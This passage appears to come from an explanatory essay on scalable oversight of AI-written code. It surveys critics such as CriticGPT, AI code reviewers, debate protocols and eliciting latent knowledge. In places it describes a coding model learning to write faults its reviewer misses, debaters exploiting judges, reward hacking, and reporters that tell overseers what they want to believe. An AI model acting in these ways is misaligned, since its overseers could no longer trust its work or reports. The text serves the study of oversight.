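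Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five small puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

However, a fixed program did the splitting in these tests, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people could split up messy, real problems. Accuracy also fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each answer depended on several smaller answers being right. Such errors could be serious for a large program. If an assistant misjudges one 200-line piece in 1,000, the chance that it judges all 5,000 pieces of a million-line program correctly is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%.

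### Faults between the modules

Splitting up a program can also hide faults that no single piece contains, such as the backup tool that deletes files without an identity check. An assistant asked whether the deletion function is correct might answer "yes, if the caller has checked the customer's identity". If only the "yes" reaches the person combining the answers, nobody asks whether the backup tool makes that check.

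Other faults can escape in the same way:

- Two modules can interpret the same number differently. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied thruster data in imperial units and another read it as metric.
- Two modules can change the same record at the same moment, so that one salary payment overwrites another.
- A necessary step can be missing from every module. A payroll system might have no code to remove the access of people who have left the company, although all the code it does have is correct.
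- An attacker can spread a backdoor over several modules so that each part seems to have an innocent purpose.

A better method would be to require every answer to include its assumptions, and then check whether the rest of the program satisfies them. For the deletion function, this check would lead to the backup tool. The method wouldn't help with assumptions nobody thought to write down.

Leike and colleagues stress that the division of the evaluation has to cover everything, because training can push any unassessed aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest that one model could propose a division while another looks for what the proposal leaves out.

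Under amplification, the finished model no longer has to split questions up, so it might detect a fault that spans several modules. But it was trained on the combined answers, and if those consistently missed such faults, it would have learned to rate faulty programs as fine.

### Critics for summaries and short programs

Early experiments at OpenAI tested a single step of this process, in which a model criticises a piece of work and a person decides what to do with the criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of passages that were roughly 1,500 to 2,800 words long. Some people also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

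The researchers had other people write misleading summaries with a hard-to-detect flaw, so they knew what there was to find. Evaluators found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The people who wrote the summaries considered 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted evaluators' criticisms, so the help didn't noticeably make evaluators accept bad criticisms. But even with help and no time limit, evaluators missed more than half of the intended flaws.

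With help, people also found something to criticise in 78% of the summaries the model had written, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In RLHF, ratings like these would have reduced the reward for flawed work.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own work improved faster. This supports the hope that AI critics can keep up with the models they review. They warn that the trend might not last if reinforcement learning trained both the writer and the critic. They also found signs that models could recognise flaws they didn't state, and no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

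In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and a program and comments on particular lines.

In one example, a user wanted a function that could open files only in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged this check because a file in a different folder, such as "/safedir-private", would also pass. The flaw is easy to confirm once it has been pointed out. But CriticGPT's review also exaggerated some less important problems in the same program.

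The researchers tested it on two kinds of bugs. For inserted bugs, they paid contractors to add subtle mistakes to ChatGPT's code and describe them. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each mistake in at least one of three attempts. Natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a human rater had already spotted. These were more realistic but easier to find.

The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with some of the software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's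 review to a person's 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The researchers could adjust this by generating 28 possible reviews and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A higher bonus favours longer reviews, which catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training.

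When people edited CriticGPT's reviews, the results were about as thorough as the originals but had fewer false alarms. People often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering. This is a sensible division of labour, but a fault the critic misses will probably stay hidden.

In a further test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its review agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters working without a critic gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it found a problem.

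The least encouraging result came from the experiment most like judging a superhuman output. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. An early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had only one at each review. A critic with more computing time might have done better, but they did not study this in detail.

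CriticGPT's other tests used typical chatbot answers of a few hundred tokens, or about 30 to 40 lines of code, and included no multi-file programs. The researchers did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, or train a coding model on the improved reviews to see whether it wrote better code. They warn that AI critics could introduce consistent mistakes of their own, which a model could then learn.

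A critic can also be right that a program is faulty but wrong about why. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects solutions in which experts have identified the actual errors. Its Python collection includes arguments that correctly call a program faulty but blame the wrong thing. A test that counted only verdicts would mark such an argument correct, but a programmer who followed it would change working code and leave the bug in place.

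### A reviewer for every pull request

By late 2025, OpenAI was using an AI reviewer on every pull request in its own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how the reviewer was trained as part of Codex, the company's coding agent. In October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

CriticGPT had only a question and a short answer to work from, but this reviewer can search the whole code base and run code. In the researchers' tests, these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. They should also help with faults between modules, because a reviewer with only the changed lines of a deletion function can't take the backup tool into account.

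The team had to choose between precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are right, and recall, the share of real faults that it reports. They favoured precision because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment should maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If a bug would later take up two hours, the reviewer should report it when at least 21% sure it is real. For a flaw that would take up only 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. For a security hole that would take up 500 hours, it falls to about one in 1,000.

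So high precision makes sense for everyday bugs but could be a mistake for rare, disastrous ones. The team lets users instruct the reviewer to report more or fewer problems. It also recommends that the automatic checks used to train a coding model catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. A reviewer that people enjoy using may therefore be unsuitable for providing the reward in training.

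The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. The reviewer clearly finds things worth fixing, but these percentages don't measure its precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change to satisfy a wrong one.

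Even experts find these comments hard to judge. In a 2025 talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to assess the reviewer, but they struggled with code that wasn't theirs. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. Her experience suggests that confirming a reported bug isn't always quick, and an evaluator with only ten minutes would have rejected those comments.

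The team also tested how much computing the reviewer needs. They gave it code with serious problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and the code's authors had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of these problems even when it used only a small fraction of the computing that had gone into writing the code. This supports the view that checking code can take less computing than writing it.

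Recall on known bugs is weak evidence of how well a reviewer finds the faults nobody has found yet. Suppose a code base contains 100 serious bugs, of which an earlier reviewer found the 40 most obvious. A new reviewer might find 36 of those but only 6 of the other 60. Its recall would be 90% on the known bugs but 42% on all 100. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the reviewer reports something new, their test can't show whether it is right until a person checks it.

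The team reports that pull requests have needed fewer bug fixes after being merged. This is better evidence because it also reflects bugs the reviewer missed, as long as somebody later discovers them. The team gives no figures, and a dormant backdoor would not show up in the number of bug fixes.

AI assistants can also help people decide where to look. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), Gros and Devanbu trained small models to estimate how likely each line of generated code was to need a correction. On a scale where 0 is no better than giving every line the average probability and 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.2. These estimates could help a reviewer with limited time, but they would also draw attention away from a fault in a line marked as safe.

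### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People who work with an AI assistant may not be overseeing it. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, which looked like evidence for scalable oversight. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data and suggests that a much simpler strategy probably contributed to the result. People answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

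This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, regardless of which ones the model gets wrong. If the person answers those and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they score 20% + 80% × 75% = 80%. But the person has caught no mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. If the model's accuracy rises to 98%, the person adds only 0.4 points, and they add nothing on questions beyond human knowledge.

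The main evidence for this explanation is that people who exchanged more than one message with the model on the factual questions were less likely to answer them correctly. That isn't what one would expect if careful questioning were exposing the model's mistakes. But people may have asked more about the harder questions, so this doesn't show that questioning the model was useless.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. They recruited 192 people without specialist knowledge for the first, which a longer preprint of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Each person answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with an AI model and could then change their answer. They knew that the model was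 usually but not always right. Its own answers were right on three of the four questions.

People's accuracy rose from 55% before talking with the model to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of its answers. They gave the right answer in 72 (about 38%) of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model had simply given the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from the model's responses. People therefore provided some real oversight, but they lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

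Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning had no significant effect either.

In the second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. The guidance gave that group no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

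When reviewing code, a programmer who expects an agent's work to be correct may also search in ways that confirm that expectation. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied did something similar when they checked an agent's plan and assumed the code followed it.

Still, a programmer can test a bug report more readily than a layperson can test a claim about contract law, and a critic that names a faulty line gives the reviewer more to work with than a general conversation does. Recchia and colleagues say that their results cover only simple methods and are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. But their standard is useful for any method, namely that an evaluator with an assistant should do better than someone who simply accepts the model's answer.

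### When the reviewer wrote the code

OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model, trained for two tasks. If that model has learned something wrong about time zones, it may write a bug and then approve it.

A model can notice many of its own mistakes on a second reading, as Saunders and colleagues showed with summaries. If it corrects those before submitting its work, the mistakes that remain are the ones it tends not to notice. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, then rereads its work and corrects the 80 it recognises. A reviewer with the same knowledge will find very few of the remaining 20, even if it has an excellent record on other people's code.

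CriticGPT started from the same base model as the ChatGPT whose code it reviewed, but its results don't show how common such shared blind spots are. One test used bugs that people had inserted, and the other used bugs that people had already found, so neither included mistakes that ChatGPT made and both CriticGPT and humans missed.

Two of Trębacz and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewer may have trouble seeing its own mistakes. People act on a smaller share of its comments on Codex's code than on human-written code, and when it has less computing time, its recall falls faster on model-written code. But Codex's bugs could also be subtler, for instance, or people might care less about fixing code they didn't write. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code but acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure this.

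An AI reviewer from another company might have different blind spots, though it would probably have learned from much of the same public code. Developers could also train one model to find flaws in another's output, as in debate.

Training could worsen a shared blind spot if it teaches the coding model to write code with problems the reviewer won't catch. Trębacz names this as a risk, particularly because the same model writes and reviews the code. The team monitors it by comparing how often the reviewer finds useful problems in AI-written and human-written code. But a falling rate for AI-written code could mean either that Codex is writing better code or that it is getting better at avoiding detection.

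### How long a chain of overseers can be

Recursive reward modelling needs several steps, and each one could go wrong. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and co-authors model a single step as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Each side has an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for its skill at that particular contest. In a standard Elo system, the overseer's chance of success is

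1/(1 + 10^((R_system − R_overseer)/400)),

where the two R's are the ratings. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, while an overseer rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance.

The researchers describe each rating as rising steadily with a model's general ability, except at both ends of the range, where it stays flat. It is flat at low ability because the model can't do the task at all, and at high ability because the model has already mastered it. After checking this pattern on a simple game, they fitted it to four kinds of oversight, including debate and the detection of backdoors in code.

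"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also studies a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper identifies conditions under which this works and calculates how many steps give the best chance of success.

To see why there is a best number of steps, suppose the final system is 800 points more able than the first overseer. Assume also that checking is easier than hiding a fault, so overseers get a 400-point head start, which gives them a 91% chance of success against a system of equal ability. The steps are equal in size and independent, and all must succeed, because a model that slipped past its overseer can't be trusted to oversee the next.

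| Number of steps | Ability gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Each smaller step is safer, but taking more steps adds chances to fail. With these numbers, four steps work best but still fail two times in three. If the head start were 600 points instead of 400, four steps would succeed 68% of the time. Leike and Wentworth's disagreement is essentially about the size of that head start.

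## Using debate between models to find the fault

Debate is an attempt to give overseers more help in judging a model's answer. A second, equally capable model attacks the answer, the two models argue, and a person decides which one won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. In a debate, the first model can respond to objections, whereas a critic's objections go straight to the judge.

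### Two models and a judge

The game has three steps:

1. Both models see a question and give an answer, which can be the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge decides which model said the most true and useful things. That model wins and the other loses.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it's warmer, but the first model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but can weigh each one when a model raises it.

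The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. There are many other reasons to prefer Alaska or Bali, but each model attacks where the other is weakest. An answer that survives a strong opponent's best objection would therefore probably survive the rest. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't evaluate the moves of two strong players but can see who won by counting the score at the end.

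All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that trains by debating a copy of itself will win more often by being honest. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question. They also admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but they argue that other training methods can also teach a model to fool its evaluators, and that debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing the deception.

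### What a weak judge could settle in theory

With an assistant that raises one objection, the judge checks a statement of the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). Debate adds more turns:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

Here q is the question, the first model chooses the statements x₀, x₂ and so on, the second chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and H is the judge's verdict. In words, the first model has an opening statement after which it can answer any reply from the second and stay on course to win.

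Irving and colleagues prove that if both models play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. It includes NP and co-NP, so it covers claims like "no username reveals the password", which may have no short certificate.

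For example, suppose a model claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Its opponent disputes this, so the model has to say how many lie in each half of the range. It might correctly say 41,538 for the lower half, but then it has to say 36,962 for the upper half to reach its total, which is two too many. The opponent disputes the count for the upper half, and the model has to split that as well. In each round, the judge only has to check that the two counts add up to the claimed total. After about 20 rounds, the models disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

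The theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned and they haven't. If a model has learned from thousands of examples that a certain kind of program tends to fail, there may be no calculation for the debaters to split in half.

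### Twenty halvings

Suppose one model, the defender, claims the million-line program is safe. The other, the challenger, says there is a fault in the second half, then narrows it to one half of that half, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 halvings reach a single line. The judge reads that line instead of spending 5,000 hours on the whole program, and a program twice as long would need only one more halving.

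A line of code is seldom right or wrong by itself. Irving and colleagues describe a version of debate for simulations that avoids this problem by halving the program's run instead of its text. Suppose the challenger claims that a certain username makes the error page display the administrator's password. The defender denies it, and must state what the computer's memory would contain halfway through the run. If the defender is wrong about the result, it must also be wrong about the first half of the run or the second. The challenger says which, and the defender states what the memory would contain at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check against the rules of the programming language. A run of a trillion steps takes 40 halvings.

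Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge needs to read. They consider a circuit, a computation made of simple gates that each combine two bits. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names one gate that it says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, which comes to at most

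log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits,

or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. This measures how much the judge reads, not how hard it is to understand, and the debaters again have unlimited power.

A debate about real code would probably be less orderly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical one about a large pull request. The challenger claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function's steps to show that it doesn't. The challenger disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the company uses a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

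### Faults that no half contains

Halving the text doesn't work for the fault in which a backup tool deletes files without checking the customer's identity. Suppose the deletion function is in the first half of the program and the backup tool in the second. The deletion function works as intended if its callers check the customer's identity, and the backup tool would be fine if the deletion function did its own check. The challenger can't truthfully say that either half is faulty on its own.

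If the two lines are at random positions in the code, the first halving separates them about half the time, and the first three separate them about 88% of the time. Repeated halving eventually separates any two lines, so this method can never find a fault that depends on both.

Stating assumptions helps here, as it does when assistants review a program in pieces. At each cut, the defender lists what each half of the code needs from the other. If the list includes the identity check, the challenger can point to the backup tool, which doesn't perform that check. If the list omits the check, the defender is claiming that the deletion function is safe no matter what calls it, and the challenger can keep halving the code until it reaches that function.

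The judge wouldn't have to read the whole list of requirements, but the defender would have to write it and the challenger would have to search it. The two halves of a large program might share thousands of functions and files, and can also affect each other through timing or memory use in ways programmers rarely write down. Halving a run of the program instead of its code avoids the need for a list, because a run in which the backup tool deletes a stranger's files includes both the call and the point where the check is missing, but the challenger has to find such a run first.

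### A fault neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The researchers fixed several problems with the rules. For example, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let opponents question a debater who hadn't seen the rest of the argument.

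Researchers couldn't fix a problem with debate that they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake in it.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has publicly identified. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors, and gives a proof that doesn't require finding them. The dishonest debater says there are no such factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can reply that one of the claims must be false, but can't say which without solving a problem nobody has solved so far. The dishonest debater can copy this reply by saying that the honest debater's proof must also contain a mistake somewhere.

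Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is known to be hard. But they found nothing similar that the honest debater could point to in the physics arguments.

A debater can build an obfuscated argument by choosing a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then arguing both that it is true and that it supports the desired answer. The debater then does the same for each of those two arguments. In the formal logic version, every round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims.

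In the halving example, a challenger that knows where the mistake is can reach it in 20 steps. If it doesn't know, it has to guess which half contains the mistake at each step, so its chance of reaching it is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

The same could happen with a program. Both models might have learned that programs built in a certain way usually leak data, but be unable to find the leak in this one. The challenger could correctly say that the program probably leaks, but a dishonest challenger could say that about any program. A judge who accepted such claims would have to reject every large program, and one who ignored them would approve some that leak.

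A deliberate backdoor is different because the defender knows where it is. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. They think this would make intentional lies easy to discover, though perhaps still hard to prove to the judge. Access to activations wouldn't help with mistakes neither model knows about.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust debate about an argument that is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few. For example, if an argument fails only when at least 10% of its steps are wrong, 30 random checks will find a wrong step about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). A claim that a program is secure is usually not this robust, because a single bad line can make it false.

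Debaters with limited computing power can establish answers only to questions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly, where the check may use random choices.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a debate that an honest model can win without unlimited computing power. The defender writes out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger searches the whole argument and names one step, which the judge checks. The paper proves that the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

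The drawback is that the full argument must exist. For code, according to the 2025 pull-request paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of documentation so complete that it already answers any plausible criticism of any part. A machine could read documentation longer than the program. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be too long even for an AI to write, although the AI's own version is short.

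The proof also requires models that can accurately predict how a person would judge any step. Because people don't always agree, the proof represents each human judgement as a probability. If these probabilities change by at most a small amount ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K·ε, where K ideally doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow, but it is still enormous. With K = 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The researchers were interested in how the required work grows, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer judgements. They leave open what happens when judges are consistently wrong about some questions, the kind of mistake that does the most damage in RLHF.

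### Making the defender find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, deals with obfuscated arguments by changing who has to find the mistake. The defender breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the challenger only estimates the probability that each one is true. The defender must then choose one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

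In the RSA-2048 example, the challenger could say that each of the dishonest defender's two claims has about a 50% chance of being true. To win, the defender would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but it doesn't know where the factors are either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest challenger wins on average against a dishonest defender, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest defender is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. The definition of stability in the first version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found and corrected the error, and the current version is from July 2026.

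A simplified example shows why stability matters. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which have to be right. The conclusion is certain if every step is certain, but only about 5% likely if every step is 97% likely. People can't reliably tell 97% from 100%, so they can't tell a sound argument from one that very likely fails, and the protocol therefore rejects both.

For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the defender to provide enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if no single test is convincing. This seems realistic for a payroll system's calculations. But the claim that nothing in a million lines leaks data looks more like the argument with 100 steps, because any line that can reach the network could make the claim false. The protocol would then reject many safe programs along with the unsafe ones, unless the defender could design the program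 so that its safety depended on a few well-supported claims.

Rejecting too much is better than approving a hidden fault, but developers might not accept it for long. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained through debate is safe. The argument relies on the protocol, so it has to assume stability. It also has to assume that the human input is good.

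### A judge who hasn't seen the text

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues made the judge weaker than the two debating programs by letting only the programs see the evidence, a picture of a handwritten digit. The programs argued for different digits and took turns showing the judge, a small neural network, single pixels, which they couldn't fake. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one chose the six pixels between them, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the lying program didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start.

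Researchers then tried the same idea with reading questions. Two recent papers, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarise what they found:

- Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages.
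- Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't.
- Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too.
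- Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, code, logic and images, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered the questions directly.

Much of the early success therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge hadn't seen. A judge with no time to read a million lines of code is in a similar position, because most of the program is effectively hidden. A challenger can supply the missing evidence by quoting the backup tool's call to the deletion function, and the judge can check the quotation against the code.

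Judging a debate about a story is quite different from judging one about code the judge can't understand. A reader who sees the right sentence of a story usually understands it, but a judge who sees the right forty lines of a program that coordinates several processors may know no more than before, and would have to rely on what the debaters say about those lines.

No single line can show that a program has no faults, even to a judge who understands all of the code, whereas one sentence can settle what happened in a story.

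### Judges who can see everything

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case.

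People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage a little, because its judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. Judgments that are right 57.6% of the time are also still a weak signal for training a model. Combining several people's votes, with some counting for more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

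An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people judged facts more accurately with debate than with consultancy. The gain was largest, at 15.2%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs. Debate would be more useful for training a model if it helped most when the judge started out wrong.

The study by Elasky and colleagues is the closest to the problem of judging code. It used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer, a copy of that model either agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the problem and the whole answer, and neither debater had to defend something it thought was false. The table shows how the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identified correct answers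 and how well it identified incorrect ones.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped with code in only one of three pairings, and that gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where debate did help, judges less often made the mistake of approving wrong answers, which teaches a model to produce hidden faults.

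In the three pairings where debate helped, the challenger was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the challenger said. In the other two, the challenger was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a challenger present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a challenger, but only 16–31% with one. These differences may explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others, but five pairings are too few to establish this well.

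When the judge saw only the challenger's opening statement, the results were about as good as with a full debate, and the verdicts were the same in 94–99% of cases. A single AI critic would have been enough for these tasks. But contest programs are short, and the judges could solve more than half of the problems themselves. A long exchange may matter more when the judge needs help to understand the first objection, which none of these experiments tested.

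They also didn't train models on the results of the debates. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that did. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. The debaters became more accurate in mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

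## Getting the model to reveal what it knows about its own code

Evaluators could try to learn whether code has faults from the model that wrote it, instead of relying on critics and debaters to examine the code. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to generate complicated code should also know, intuitively, whether the code does what the user asked. If that is right, evaluators don't have to understand a million lines themselves, but they do need a way to extract what the model knows.

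A model "knows" something in this sense if the numbers it computes as it works contain the information in a usable form, even if it never puts that information into words. Models seem to know more than they state, as Saunders and colleagues' tests on summaries suggested.

But a model can't reveal a fault it doesn't know about. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the Rust version of Bun. At ten tokens a line, its million lines would come to about ten million tokens, so probably no copy had the whole program in its context window. If one copy wrote the deletion function and another wrote the backup tool that skips the identity check, both might be unaware that the program had a fault. Extracting a model's knowledge should work better for shortcuts it took knowingly and backdoors it planted.

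### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. An AI protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. For each possible series of actions, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

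Some actions, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, could make the video look good without keeping the diamond safe. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so the information is somewhere inside it even though it doesn't appear in the video. For a generated program, the successful demonstration and the passing tests correspond to the video.

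The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI can fool. They would rather add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the AI's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can't provide reliable answers for complicated situations, so the researchers would train the reporter on simple ones and hope it stayed accurate on the rest.

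Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator takes what the AI has worked out and puts it into terms people understand.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator agree wherever people judge correctly. If the camera has been fooled, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. The simulator would likewise report no backdoor in a program where one is well hidden, because a reviewer would believe there was none.

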